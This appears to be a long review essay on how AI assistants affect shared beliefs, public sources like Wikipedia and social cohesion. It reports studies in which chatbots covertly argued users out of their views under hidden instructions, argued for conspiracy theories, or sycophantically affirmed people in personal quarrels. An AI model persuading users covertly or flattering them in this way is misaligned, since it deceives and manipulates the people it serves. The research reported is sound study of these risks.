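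In the last experiment, truthful arguments changed what people were willing to say in public more than false ones did. Participants wrote a social media post about their theory and rated how likely they were to share it. After a model argued against the theory, the share who would post in support of it fell by 24 percentage points. After Claude or Grok argued for it, that share rose by less than 9 points, even though private belief had risen sharply. People may be more careful about what they repeat than about what they believe. If so, false claims would spread more slowly, but false beliefs would be harder for others to notice.

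Corrections also changed people's beliefs. In the first experiment, participants who had heard the case for a conspiracy then talked to a second chatbot that rebutted the false claims. Their belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. But the correction came within minutes, and the researchers also told participants that the first chatbot had misled them. Someone who gets a wrong answer outside an experiment is rarely told so, and may repeat it for months before seeing a correction.

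Participants' political views did not reliably affect how easily the models persuaded them. People who trusted AI more shifted their views more in both directions, while frequent AI users shifted less. If the same holds for everyday answers, a shared source could influence all political camps about equally, at least while none sees it as hostile.

### Eight weeks of hidden arguments

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion under conditions closer to everyday use. They built a chatbot with the usual features, such as web search and voice conversations, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After giving people four weeks to get used to the chatbot, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups.

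For one group, the chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against the user's view on universal basic income, a policy of regular cash payments to everyone. It was told to do this briefly, at most once per conversation, and only when the subject fitted in naturally. The other two groups used the same chatbot without the instruction. At the end of the eight weeks, people in one of these two groups also had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

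The hidden arguments moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. The researchers calculated that in a vote on payments of $1,500 a month, the open conversation would have shifted the result by 21 percentage points and the hidden arguments by 1 point, which was too little to distinguish from chance.

One reason for the difference is that 40% of the people in the hidden-argument group never came across the subject of basic income. The researchers had chosen it because it comes up naturally in discussions of jobs and money. After five weeks, only a third of the group had come across it, so the researchers gave everyone an economics news story and suggested questions about money. The chatbot still raised basic income in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations. Abortion and immigration came up even less often, in 0.04%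 and 0.3% of conversations.

Low exposure can't explain most of the difference, however. The hidden instruction raised the share of people who heard at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points, so the effect on those who heard one because of the instruction was roughly

0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

That is still only about a fifth of the open conversation's effect. People whose earlier conversations suggested they would hear more of the arguments did hear more, but they weren't more persuaded.

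The arguments were also short. The sentences that mentioned basic income totaled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation. The chatbot's models could persuade people when the conversation was about basic income. In a separate test, a single such conversation with either model moved opinions by more than half a standard deviation.

Timing probably made the difference look larger, because the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, while many of the hidden arguments were weeks old. If the effect of the open conversation faded as quickly as in Hackenburg's study, 0.13 to 0.15 standard deviations would remain after a month, which is still about four times the effect of the hidden arguments.

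People in the hidden-argument group were slightly more likely than those with the ordinary chatbot to think that their chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it. A company that wanted to steer its users quietly could make its assistant raise politics more often, but more users would notice. Velez and colleagues add that outsiders could look for hidden persuasion by regularly asking assistants the same questions and watching for changes in the answers.

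### Questions that people ask for themselves

The field experiment is good evidence that an assistant can't easily change people's political opinions by slipping arguments into conversations about other things. But the fear that assistants could fracture shared reality is mainly about people who ask a factual question and believe the answer. These users raise the subject themselves and the whole reply is about it, so the two main obstacles to the hidden arguments don't apply.

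People may rarely ask assistants about politics. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that elections and voting made up about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, while politics, public policy and social issues together made up about 5.75%. When people do discuss politics, they mostly want information. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* reports that most political conversations produced explanations and analysis, and only 3% ended in advice or a recommendation. Factual answers are therefore more important to study than attempts to persuade.

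Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues came closer to testing this in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025). They asked 1,147 people in Britain to research claims about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19, some with a chatbot and others with a search engine. The chatbot users finished 6% to 10% sooner. Afterwards, both groups believed true claims more and false ones less, by nearly the same amount, so people did take in the chatbot's answers on these subjects.

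In further trials with 1,711 people, the researchers told GPT-4o either to support whatever the user already believed or to argue for a randomly chosen side. Neither instruction detectably changed the results, whereas in Rathje's experiments validating chatbots made political opinions more extreme. This suggests that sycophancy may do less harm when someone is checking whether a specific claim is true.

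But the comparison used average beliefs, so it could have missed people moving apart. Suppose a flattering chatbot makes one person 10 points surer that a claim is true and another 10 points surer that it is false. The average stays the same, but the gap between them grows by 20 points. Luettgau's team also looked for changes in extremism, but counted only people whose political views crossed the middle of the scale, which would miss anyone who became more certain of an existing view. The study used models from 2024, and all four subjects had been in the news for years, which probably helped the models answer accurately.

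*DeliberationBench* (2026) had Americans discuss 12 topics with one of six models, and the gap between the average opinions of Democrats and Republicans barely changed. The gap had narrowed in the deliberative polls used for comparison, where citizens read balanced briefings and debated with each other. The six models had very similar effects on users' opinions. The small change in the party gap is evidence from real people against the convergence that the Financial Times simulation predicted, and also against divergence. But the researchers hadn't planned this analysis in advance, and beliefs about facts could change while opinions stayed equally far apart.

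The field experiment can't show whether an assistant would drive people apart either, because its chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against each person's view on basic income. If it had been more persuasive, the two sides would have moved closer together. An assistant that confirms each user's view would have an easier task, since it wouldn't have to overcome their resistance. Its bias might also be harder to detect, because people tend to see bias in an assistant that challenges them.

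No one knows how assistants affect beliefs over several years. The weekly surveys found no sign that the effect of the hidden arguments was growing, and people may forget old arguments as fast as they hear new ones. If the effect had instead grown at a constant rate, it would have reached about 0.22 standard deviations in a year (0.034 × 52 ÷ 8). Repeating a factual answer could have a different effect, especially if someone relies on that answer to interpret later news. To find out, researchers would have to follow users of different assistants for years and regularly ask them the same factual questions.

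### An assistant from the other side

People may be less persuaded by an assistant if they come to see it as a political opponent. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, studied 2,144 Americans who held a belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control is beneficial. ChatGPT, instructed to be truthful, tried to change their minds in three rounds of conversation.

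Before the conversation, some participants read a message saying that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed. In the strongest version, they also saw a picture of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party: Donald Trump for Democrats and Nancy Pelosi for Republicans. Agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 among participants who saw no message, and by 0.86 points, or 28% less, among those who saw the strongest one. The share who abandoned the belief was 34% without a message and 22% with the strongest one. The effect was similar for Democrats and Republicans.

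Participants who saw the strongest message wrote more to ChatGPT and argued back more. But they were less willing to use AI again to challenge their opinions, and trusted it slightly less in general.

A warning that doesn't mention parties can reduce persuasion even more. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some participants that people can instruct language models to persuade and that the models may present only one side of an issue. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, such warnings cut the change in participants' views by about half without significantly reducing their trust in AI. Telling people which side the chatbot would take provided no clear additional protection.

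Whether such resistance protects people depends on what they are resisting. Orchinik and Rand's chatbots tried to change opinions on subjects with reasonable arguments on both sides, so resistance did little obvious harm. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, resistance helped people keep mistaken beliefs. Neither experiment compared a warning's effects on true and false claims, which would be the best test of whether the warning produces calibrated trust.

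Suppose an assistant is right 90% of the time, and a warning makes someone reject, at random, 28 of 100 answers they would otherwise have believed. On average, they avoid about 3 false beliefs but miss about 25 true ones. The same warning would be much more useful if the assistant were usually wrong.

Distrust on one side can also make factual beliefs diverge when an assistant tells everyone the truth. DiGiuseppe and Robison's results imply that if two political camps shared an economic misconception and only one had seen the strongest message, the camps' average beliefs would end up 0.34 points apart (1.20 − 0.86). Both camps would be better informed than before but would disagree more. Even without a message, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think that ChatGPT was biased against their party.

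The message made people more resistant to the other side's assistant, but a 28% reduction still leaves most of the effect. In a study by He and colleagues, people likewise followed fact-checks from bots that leaned the other way. In the first experiment, participants could see each bot's political leaning from its sources, but nobody had warned them about bias. The risk to shared reality is greater if suspicion stops people from asking the other side's assistant at all.

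## The weakening of public sources that everyone draws on

People who distrust each other's assistants can still settle a dispute if both accept a public source, such as an encyclopedia, an official statistic or a newspaper. Assistants could weaken these sources by answering questions with their facts, so that people no longer visit, write for or pay for them.

Newspapers earn money from readers through advertisements and subscriptions. Wikipedia has no advertisements and, according to Pew Research Center, depends on donations and mostly volunteer editors. On Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, a public answer helps everyone who later has the same problem. A programmer who asks an assistant instead may get her answer sooner, but nobody else can read it.

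### Fewer visits

*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) analysed 68,879 Google searches by 900 people. About 18% of the searches produced an AI Overview, the summary that Google places above its results. People clicked on a result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. They very rarely clicked on the sources cited in the summary. The summaries may not have caused this difference, because Google shows them mainly for questions that a few sentences can answer, and people might click less on those searches anyway.

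*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) compares about 500,000 English Wikipedia articles with their German versions to isolate the effect of Google's AI summaries. The comparison relies on the fact that Google made the summaries standard in the United States in May 2024 but not in the European Union until 2025.

| | Average monthly visits per article from search engines, December 2023 to April 2024 | May to December 2024 | Change |
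|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4,222 | 3,559 | −15.7% |
| German | 624 | 557 | −10.8% |

English articles kept 84.3% of their visits and German ones kept 89.2%, so English visits fell by about 5.5% relative to German ones (0.843 ÷ 0.892 = 0.945). Relative to French articles, they fell by 4.8%. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate the loss at about 100 million visits a month. Most of the fall in English visits had other causes, since German visits also fell by more than 10%.

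The effect on people who saw the summaries was probably larger, because only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States. If American readers accounted for the whole effect, their visits fell by 12% to 14%. *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026) reports that Google disputes the study's measure of visits.

Visits kept falling after the study ended. In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, said that human page views were down roughly 8% from the same months of 2024. It reached this figure after improving its bot detection in response to a surge of apparently human traffic from Brazil. The foundation blamed both generative AI and social media (quoted in FlowingData, 2025), so the 8% isn't an estimate of AI's effect alone.

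Chatbots affect small websites most. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* describes a study of 2,041 Americans who began using chatbots regularly during the tools' first year. Their web searches didn't change for about five months, then fell by 21.7%. Traffic to the 500 most popular sites didn't fall significantly, but traffic to the millions of least popular sites, which are mostly small, fell by 41.8%. Wikipedia seemed unaffected in 2023. These results are mildly reassuring for shared reality, because large sites are the sources most people have in common. But a small site may be the only one that covers a town or a rare disease.

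News publishers report large losses of search traffic. Business Insider's traffic from search engines fell by 55% between April 2022 and April 2025, and the company cut 21% of its staff. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) cites a survey in which premium publishers' visits from Google fell by a median of 10% year on year over eight weeks in mid-2025. AI summaries can't explain all of this. UCLA Anderson Review cites an analysis in which searches without a summary also lost 41% of their clicks in a year, for unclear reasons. Google says that total clicks are "relatively stable". Newsroom job cuts matter more for correcting errors than lost visits do, because somebody has to gather the evidence that assistants summarise.

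### Fewer contributions

Contributions have fallen most clearly on Stack Overflow. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) cites research which found that the number of questions fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release, relative to similar platforms and to regions with restricted access to ChatGPT. The decline has continued since.

Kallel and El Louadi point out that programmers may be doing the same reasoning in less visible places, such as private chats or a company's internal wiki. The knowledge would still exist, but outsiders couldn't read or challenge it. The site may also have already answered some of the missing questions, which would make their loss smaller.

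There is no clear evidence that ChatGPT has reduced editing on Wikipedia. *Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement* (2024) compared activity before and after ChatGPT's release in several languages. Edits fell significantly in Farsi, Russian and Vietnamese, whose speakers mostly lived where ChatGPT was unavailable. Among the languages spoken where it was available, edits fell significantly only in Italian. *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (2025) found that articles resembling ChatGPT's answers lost views compared with other articles, but its evidence that they also lost edits was inconclusive.

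Correcting errors in a public source depends more on people editing it than on people visiting it. Someone who never opens Wikipedia can still benefit when a volunteer fixes an article, if her assistant draws on the new version. But she doesn't see the public record of who changed the article, what they cited and who objected. Two people who disagree can inspect that record together, whereas an assistant's answer gives them only the result.

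### An economic model of knowledge collapse

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models how far such a decline could go. In the model, people make decisions that require both general and context-specific knowledge. General knowledge, such as how a disease works, is useful to everyone, while context-specific knowledge, such as one patient's symptoms, is about a single case. A doctor who knows the symptoms but doesn't understand the disease can't treat it, so the model gives context-specific knowledge no value on its own.

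When people put effort into learning about their own situation, they also add a little to the general knowledge that their community pools and passes on. Each person's contribution is too small to benefit them noticeably, so they make the effort only to help with their own situation. If an AI system gives them good advice about it, they have less reason to learn, and the community learns less even though each decision may improve.

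The model measures the stock of general knowledge by its precision, which is 1 divided by the remaining uncertainty (the variance). From one period to the next,

1 ÷ next stock = 1 ÷ (current stock + new learning) + drift

Drift represents changes in the world that make old knowledge out of date. Suppose the stock is 5, people add 5 through learning, and drift is 0.1. The right-hand side is then 0.2, so the stock stays at 5. If AI permanently halves new learning to 2.5, the stock falls to 4.3 in the next period and eventually settles at about 3.9, roughly a fifth below its original level.

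Knowledge collapses only if people keep putting less effort into learning as the stock of general knowledge shrinks. They have some reason to do so, because learning about their own case is worth less when general knowledge is poor. Whether knowledge collapses depends on the elasticity of effort, or how strongly people respond to the reward for learning. With an elasticity of 6, a 1% smaller reward reduces effort by about 6%. The critical value is 4. The table shows what happens when an already small stock halves again.

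| Elasticity of effort | Effort needed to maintain the smaller stock, compared with before | Effort people actually make, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 50% |
| 4 | 25% | 25% |
| 6 | 25% | 12.5% |

With an elasticity of 2, people do more than enough to maintain the smaller stock of general knowledge, so it recovers, though AI can still leave the community with less than it would otherwise have had. With an elasticity of 6, people do too little to maintain it, so the stock shrinks further and they cut their effort again.

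When the elasticity is above 4, the outcome also depends on how accurate the AI is. Up to a certain accuracy, a community that starts with plenty of general knowledge keeps most of it, while one that starts below a tipping point loses it all. Beyond that accuracy, every community eventually loses its general knowledge.

People in the model are therefore best off when AI's accuracy is limited to a level the MIT Stone Center calls a "sweet spot". Acemoglu and colleagues show that a regulator could reach that level by suspending AI recommendations until general knowledge recovers, then permanently capping their accuracy. In the model, better ways of pooling what people learn always help, and they make a collapse of general knowledge less likely.

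#### What the result depends on

Nobody has measured the elasticity, which Kallel and El Louadi consider the model's biggest gap. It probably varies widely, because doctors and lawyers must keep learning to keep their licences, while someone fixing a spreadsheet may stop learning as soon as an assistant can fix it for them.

The basic model also assumes that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. Kallel and El Louadi's counterexample is AlphaFold, whose predictions of protein structures are available to all biologists. Acemoglu and colleagues extend the model to allow for this possibility. If AI supplies some general knowledge, the stock of general knowledge never falls to zero, but more accurate personal advice still reduces it. If AI also improves the pooling of human knowledge, the stock can survive, provided this improvement is fast enough. Robbins objects in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*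 that the model's generations are identical and never overlap, which leaves out older people who pass on what they know.

In this model, everyone in a community shares the same pooled knowledge and makes the same estimate of the general facts, so even after a complete collapse they would still agree, but they would all be equally ignorant. Disagreement would arise between communities that pool their knowledge separately. Small pools are also more vulnerable to collapse, so a society that had already split into groups with separate sources would be at greater risk of losing knowledge too.

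### The "vicious cycle" headlines

*AI chatbots are slowly choking humanity* (Cawley, October 2026) reported that a "vicious cycle" could cause global knowledge collapse. The article was probably based on a study led by the University of Copenhagen, which the Ukrainian broadcaster 24 Канал covered the same day in *Штучний інтелект звужує кругозір людства і загрожує глобальним колапсом знань* (2026). Here "knowledge collapse" means that people see an ever narrower range of ideas, even if the total amount of knowledge stays the same. The term has a different meaning in the economic model.

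For *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) asked 27 language models about 155 topics, wording each request in 200 ways. They split the answers into about 70 million claims and grouped those with the same meaning. They then calculated the effective number of different claims, which gives less weight to rare claims. A model that makes two claims equally often scores 2, but a model that makes one of them 90% of the time scores about 1.4.

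*AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), from the University of Copenhagen, reports that every model gave less varied information than a collection of the top 40 Google results for each topic. Even the most varied model, GPT-5, gave information that was at least 18.7% less varied. But hardly anyone reads 40 web pages on a topic, so the gap between what chatbot users and typical Google users see may be much smaller. More varied information can also include more false claims, which the study didn't count separately.

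The study found no vicious cycle. The models' answers had become substantially more varied over three years, and letting models search the web generally increased variety further. The researchers didn't measure what people learned from the answers, or whether narrow answers led to narrower training data for the next models.

More uniform answers could help people agree, but the account they agree on might be one country's. On subjects specific to a country, such as its historical figures, the models' built-in knowledge was closer to English Wikipedia than to Wikipedia in the local language.

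### AI text in public sources

Two bogus papers about the made-up eye condition were enough for language models to repeat the false claim, which shows how easily such claims can enter the sources that assistants use. There was presumably little else to read about the condition, and certainly no genuine research, whereas two bogus papers about diabetes would be lost among thousands of sound ones. People planted this claim, but AI would be learning from AI if somebody published an assistant's answer about the condition and a later model learned from it. If 1,000 people published such answers, a model would find 1,002 documents about the condition, 1,000 of them derived from the original two papers.

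A large share of new web text already comes from AI. The AI Downside's *Model Collapse* (2026) cites Pew research that found signs of AI writing in over a third of the web pages published since ChatGPT came out. Axios' *AI's brain is getting bloated with AI content* (2026) cites an estimate by the company Graphite that AI wrote about half of all article-style pages. These figures are rough because it's hard to tell whether AI wrote a text. AI-written pages may be accurate, and many have few readers.

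Training a model on its own output can ruin it. Science News' *Here's why turning to AI to train future AIs* describes an experiment in which researchers repeatedly trained a language model on text from its previous version. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits. Rare facts are especially vulnerable. If a fact appears in one in 1,000 documents, a random sample of 1,000 documents has a 37% chance of missing it (0.999^1000). A model trained only on a sample that misses the fact can't learn it, and neither can later models trained only on that model's output.

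Developers can largely avoid model collapse by choosing their training data carefully. When researchers kept some of the original text in the training data, the damage was minor, and *The internet is full of AI slop* (Caswell, 2026) reports newer research suggesting that even tiny amounts of human data may prevent collapse. But curated training data doesn't protect an assistant that searches the live web. Before the 2026 midterms, several chatbots repeated errors from Ballot Brief, an AI-built site. Their developers could have excluded it from the training data, but the chatbots could still have found it through search.

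AI models can also learn from beliefs they helped create. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, by Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, studies an AI system that learns from people's beliefs and feeds a summary back to them. Some ways of weighting the training data reliably improve what people learn if the system updates slowly enough, but none do if it updates too quickly. This is probably because people need time to gather their own evidence. If the system updates before they have done so, its last answer, repeated by users, gets counted as new evidence for itself.

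In the same paper, replacing several specialised systems with one global system made people's beliefs less accurate on at least one subject. Having everybody use one assistant might therefore help people agree but make it harder for them to find out the truth.

### What could keep public sources going

Assistants could send more people to their sources. Digital Watch's *Wikipedia faces traffic decline as AI and social video reshape online search* reports that Wikimedia has asked AI companies and search engines to do this. Links already help some sites. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite a study in which comments on Reddit increased after its communities were exposed to Google's AI Overviews. These summaries often cite Reddit, which seldom appears among the top ordinary results, so Reddit has more visibility to gain than Wikipedia, which already ranks near the top.

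In June 2026 Britain's competition regulator ordered Google to add clear links to publishers inside its AI answers and to let publishers keep their content out of those answers. Google has up to nine months to comply. The links may not bring many visits if people still rarely click on them. The right to opt out gives publishers more bargaining power, but if careful publishers use it, the answers will have to rely on the remaining sources.

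Licensing payments could support reporting even without visits. Reddit already has a data-sharing agreement with Google. Such payments would help newspapers, which can use the money to hire reporters, more than Wikipedia, which needs volunteers. The Wikimedia Foundation fears that "fewer volunteers may grow and enrich the content" as visits fall, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors*. Payments are also likely to go mainly to large publishers, although small sites have lost the largest share of their traffic to chatbots.

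More accurate assistants would reduce the harm from weaker sources but wouldn't replace everything those sources do. In *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, Hila (2024) argues that reliable answers discourage people from learning the underlying reasons that they would need to persuade others.

The most promising reply is that assistants can help people contribute. Kallel and El Louadi suggest that an assistant could help a doctor turn a difficult case into a published report, or a programmer turn a quick fix into documentation. If programmers solved half as many problems themselves but published twice as large a share of the solutions, the number of published solutions would stay the same.

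Wikipedia shows early but mixed signs of this weakening. *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System* (2026) cites research in which language models made it easier for new editors to start but raised the standard expected of their contributions. In interviews, editors and other experts said that AI writing tools might make editors more productive but might also spread misinformation. Volunteers would then have more text to check.

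## Whether differing beliefs weaken social cohesion

Even if assistants gave people different facts and weakened the public sources that could settle their disputes, society might remain as cohesive as before. Writers who fear for shared reality often assume that cohesion would suffer. Testing that assumption requires a definition of social cohesion that doesn't include agreement on facts.

*Social Protection and Social Cohesion in Times of the COVID-19 Pandemic* adopts a three-part definition of social cohesion: trust, an inclusive identity and cooperation for the common good. The definition covers relations among people and between people and the state. *Disentangling the Relationship Between Social Protection and Social Cohesion* argues for keeping such definitions "thin", which means leaving out causes such as inequality and outcomes such as peace. If equality or shared facts were part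 of the definition, researchers couldn't test whether inequality or differing beliefs harm cohesion. The United Nations publication *Social Cohesion* likewise warns national statistical offices that a very broad definition loses its analytical value.

Researchers usually measure trust in strangers with one survey question, quoted in *Gender Differences in the Social Pathways Linking Neighborhood Disadvantage to Depressive Symptoms*, which asks whether most people can be trusted or whether "you can't be too careful" in dealing with them. The answers correlate with honesty in experiments. Surveys can measure cooperation by asking whether neighbours are willing to help each other, and relations with the state by asking whether people would accept an election result or court ruling that went against them. Affective polarisation is narrower than any of these, since someone can despise the other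 party and still help a stranger.

### Why cooperation might need common knowledge

Suppose two villages can protect themselves from a flood with a wall that works only if both help build it. Helping costs each village 4, and a finished wall is worth 10 to each, so a village should help only if it thinks there is more than a 40% chance that the other will. If both have heard an accurate flood warning but each suspects that the other dismissed it as a hoax, both may decide not to help, because the danger is known to both but isn't common knowledge.

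Courts depend on similar expectations. A ruling about who owns a field is useful mainly because the owner expects the police, the bank and the neighbours to treat it as final.

People need some shared beliefs to cooperate, but they can disagree about many facts. Two villages could build a flood wall together even if one blamed the flooding on climate change and the other blamed blocked drains.

#### A model of how common ground forms

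Ye and colleagues simulated how shared expectations could arise from conversations alone. Their model has 500 agents, or simulated people, in a network of tight clusters with a few links between them. Each agent has a certainty, from −1 to 1, about whether others know each of several competing pieces of information, such as rival slang terms. This certainty is separate from whether the information is true.

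At each step, one agent (the sender) mentions a piece of information to a neighbour, usually one that the sender thinks is widely known. The neighbour accepts or rejects it, with

chance of accepting = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−5*x*))

Here *x* is the neighbour's own certainty. A neighbour at 0 accepts half the time, one at 0.4 accepts 88% of the time, and one at −0.4 only 12%. The neighbour's reply may then get lost. The sender's certainty becomes

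new certainty = 0.8 × old certainty + 0.2 × response

Acceptance counts as 1 and rejection as −1, so a sender at 0.5 moves to 0.6 after an acceptance and 0.2 after a rejection. If no reply arrives, the sender moves to 0.2 if it interprets silence as rejection, 0.4 if it interprets it as neutral and 0.6 if it interprets it as acceptance. A neighbour who accepts also becomes more certain of that piece of information, and gradually less certain of the ones that didn't come up.

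| How senders interpret silence | Chance that a reply is lost | Typical result with 2 pieces of information | Typical result with 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As rejection | 10% | One common ground | About 2 clusters |
| As neutral | 50% | About 2 clusters | About 12 clusters |
| As acceptance | 50% | Several clusters | No common ground |

In the last case, more than 30% of agents ended up outside any cluster. They kept mentioning things that others didn't recognise because they got no feedback that this was happening.

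Agents with many pieces of information to choose from could settle into separate clusters even when they nearly always received replies. They were most likely to unite when replies often got lost and senders took silence as rejection, because they then quickly gave up on most of the options. Ye and colleagues suggest that online platforms could encourage common ground by promoting the norm that silence means rejection. Reducing the number of competing options would also help.

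An assistant that agrees with its user could have the same effect as misread silence, because the user gains acceptance without learning what anyone else knows. This is only an analogy, since the model doesn't include assistants.

The model also differs greatly from a real society. Ye and colleagues chose the "offline" and "online" settings because they seemed reasonable, and did not measure them. The model has no broadcaster that everyone hears, and its agents have no evidence that would make a true claim more likely to survive than a false one, so it suits slang better than beliefs about election results. A run with 16 pieces of information lasts 8 million steps, so each agent is the sender about 16,000 times. People in a real dispute rarely get so many chances to work out what others think. The agents also never do anything together, so the model shows how common ground might break up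 but only assumes that cooperation depends on it.

### Living with disagreement

Many societies have lasted for generations while their members disagreed deeply about facts. Americans have argued for more than a century about whether humans evolved. For most of the time since President Kennedy's assassination, a majority have told pollsters that there was a conspiracy, although the Warren Commission investigated and concluded otherwise. Through both disputes, Americans have kept trading, serving on juries and holding elections.

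Examples like these are easy to find partly because the countries survived, and they show only that any harm from the disagreements was bearable. Little in daily life depends on who shot Kennedy, whereas an election depends directly on agreement about who won. After the 2020 presidential election, many Republicans believed that Donald Trump had won, and a crowd stormed the Capitol to stop Congress from certifying the result. The courts rejected the legal challenges and Joe Biden took office, so the institutions kept working, but disagreement over this single fact clearly damaged relations between citizens and the state.

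Dislike between political camps, known as affective polarisation, can grow without factual disagreement. It is only moderately related even to disagreement over policy, and a person can come to dislike opponents for their religion, their manners or what they said about that person's own side. Showing that it has grown independently of factual disagreement would require surveys that tracked both in the same population for years.

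Correcting people's factual beliefs may not change their loyalties either. In *Taking Fact-Checks Literally But Not Seriously?* (2020), Nyhan, Porter and colleagues showed Americans fact-checks of claims Trump made during the 2016 campaign. Even his supporters' beliefs became more accurate, but people's opinions of Trump did not measurably change. Fact-checks may affect feelings about ordinary political opponents differently from feelings about a candidate.

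#### Chatbots that defied expectations

*Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026) tested feelings about ordinary opponents more directly. In September 2025, 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans each chose a political issue and described their position. They then had up to four exchanges with a chatbot speaking as a Democrat or a Republican. The researchers randomly varied whether the chatbot spoke as a member of the participant's own party and whether it agreed with the participant.

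Participants rated their warmth towards each party from 0 to 100. Before the conversation, they felt 47.5 points warmer towards their own party on average. The table compares three of the groups with participants whose chatbot came from their own party and agreed with them.

| Chatbot | Difference in the warmth gap | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Other party, agreed | −5.3 points | Warmer feelings towards the other party |
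| Own party, disagreed | −3.1 points | Cooler feelings towards their own party |
| Other party, disagreed | −3.0 points | Warmer feelings towards the other party |

The last effect disappeared when the researchers counted only participants who had correctly understood the chatbot's position. The first effect is large for this kind of research. By the paper's estimate, a two-point change reverses about three years' growth in American partisan animosity, so 5.3 points would reverse about eight years' growth.

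Participants' own positions on the issue did not detectably become more moderate or more extreme. This is fairly good evidence that hostility can change while disagreement stays the same, although the disagreement was about policy. But participants who met an agreeing chatbot from the other party placed that party 11 points closer to their own position on a 100-point scale.

People's picture of the other party is a belief about a matter of fact, since surveys can establish what Democrats and Republicans think. An assistant that exaggerated how extreme the other party is might do more harm to cohesion than one that got the inflation rate wrong.

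However, everyone in the experiment talked to a chatbot, so part of the difference could be because the agreeable own-party chatbot made participants more hostile. When 1,627 of the participants answered a second survey at least four weeks later, the only remaining effect was that people whose own-party chatbot had disagreed with them placed their party further from their own position than the comparison group did. A smaller gap in how much people like the two sides might not improve cohesion at all when it comes from liking their own side less.

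Participants were also less satisfied with the three other chatbots than with the agreeable one from their own party, and less willing to have such discussions again. Few people would choose to use them daily. In another two-session experiment, with 527 Americans, *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026) found that structured dialogues in line with participants' attitudes reduced polarisation more than dialogues that went against them, when measured immediately afterwards.

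### Helping a group find common ground

An assistant can also work for a whole group. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024) describes experiments with 5,734 participants in which small groups discussed social and political questions through an AI mediator. Google DeepMind built the mediator, known as the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas.

*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) explains how an AI mediator works. Each person writes a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model drafts a set of statements, for example 32, that might express the group's common ground. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and the system combines the predicted rankings as in a ranked-choice election. The participants themselves then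 rank the leading drafts and criticise the winner, and the mediator revises it. A round takes about 15 minutes.

The simulated election matters because a language model that only summarised the opinions might favour the most common or most fluently written one. When the researchers removed parts of the system to see what each contributed, they found that the election contributed most to the high levels of endorsement. The first statements weighted majority and minority views in proportion to the number of people who held them, while the revised statements tended to give minority views more weight than that.

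Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators; *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) puts the share at just over 56%. The machine wrote a statement in seconds, while people took several minutes. Groups were less divided afterwards, and according to Tessler, the lead author, simply sharing opinions did not have this effect.

Unlike private answers from an assistant, the process makes the extent of a group's agreement common knowledge, because everyone reads the same statement and knows that the others have read it and voted on it. But the statements mostly express opinions, and a group could unite behind one that rests on a false claim. In addition, most of the researchers worked for the company that built the system.

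*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* reports Volpe's deeper objection that a system designed to maximise agreement may conflict with the purpose of deliberation. Habermas himself didn't think discussion should be organised to produce consensus. If a machine finds wording that nobody minds, people may never discover that they disagree about something important.

### Advice that hardens quarrels

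Assistants can affect people's relationships without changing their beliefs about public affairs. Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans to study what happens when people ask a sycophantic chatbot about a personal quarrel.

In the first two experiments, 1,605 participants imagined themselves in one of four situations from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's users had judged the person to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had taken that person's side. Participants, who did not know the forum's verdict, read a reply that either affirmed their behaviour or agreed with the forum. In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot that either affirmed or disapproved of their behaviour. All participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they were in the right and how willing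 they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

| Experiment | Effect of the affirming reply on feeling in the right | Effect on willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, varying how warm the reply sounded | +2.04 points (62%) | −1.45 points (28%) |
| Imagined quarrel, varying whether the reply supposedly came from a person or an AI | +1.53 points (43%) | −1.03 points (21%) |
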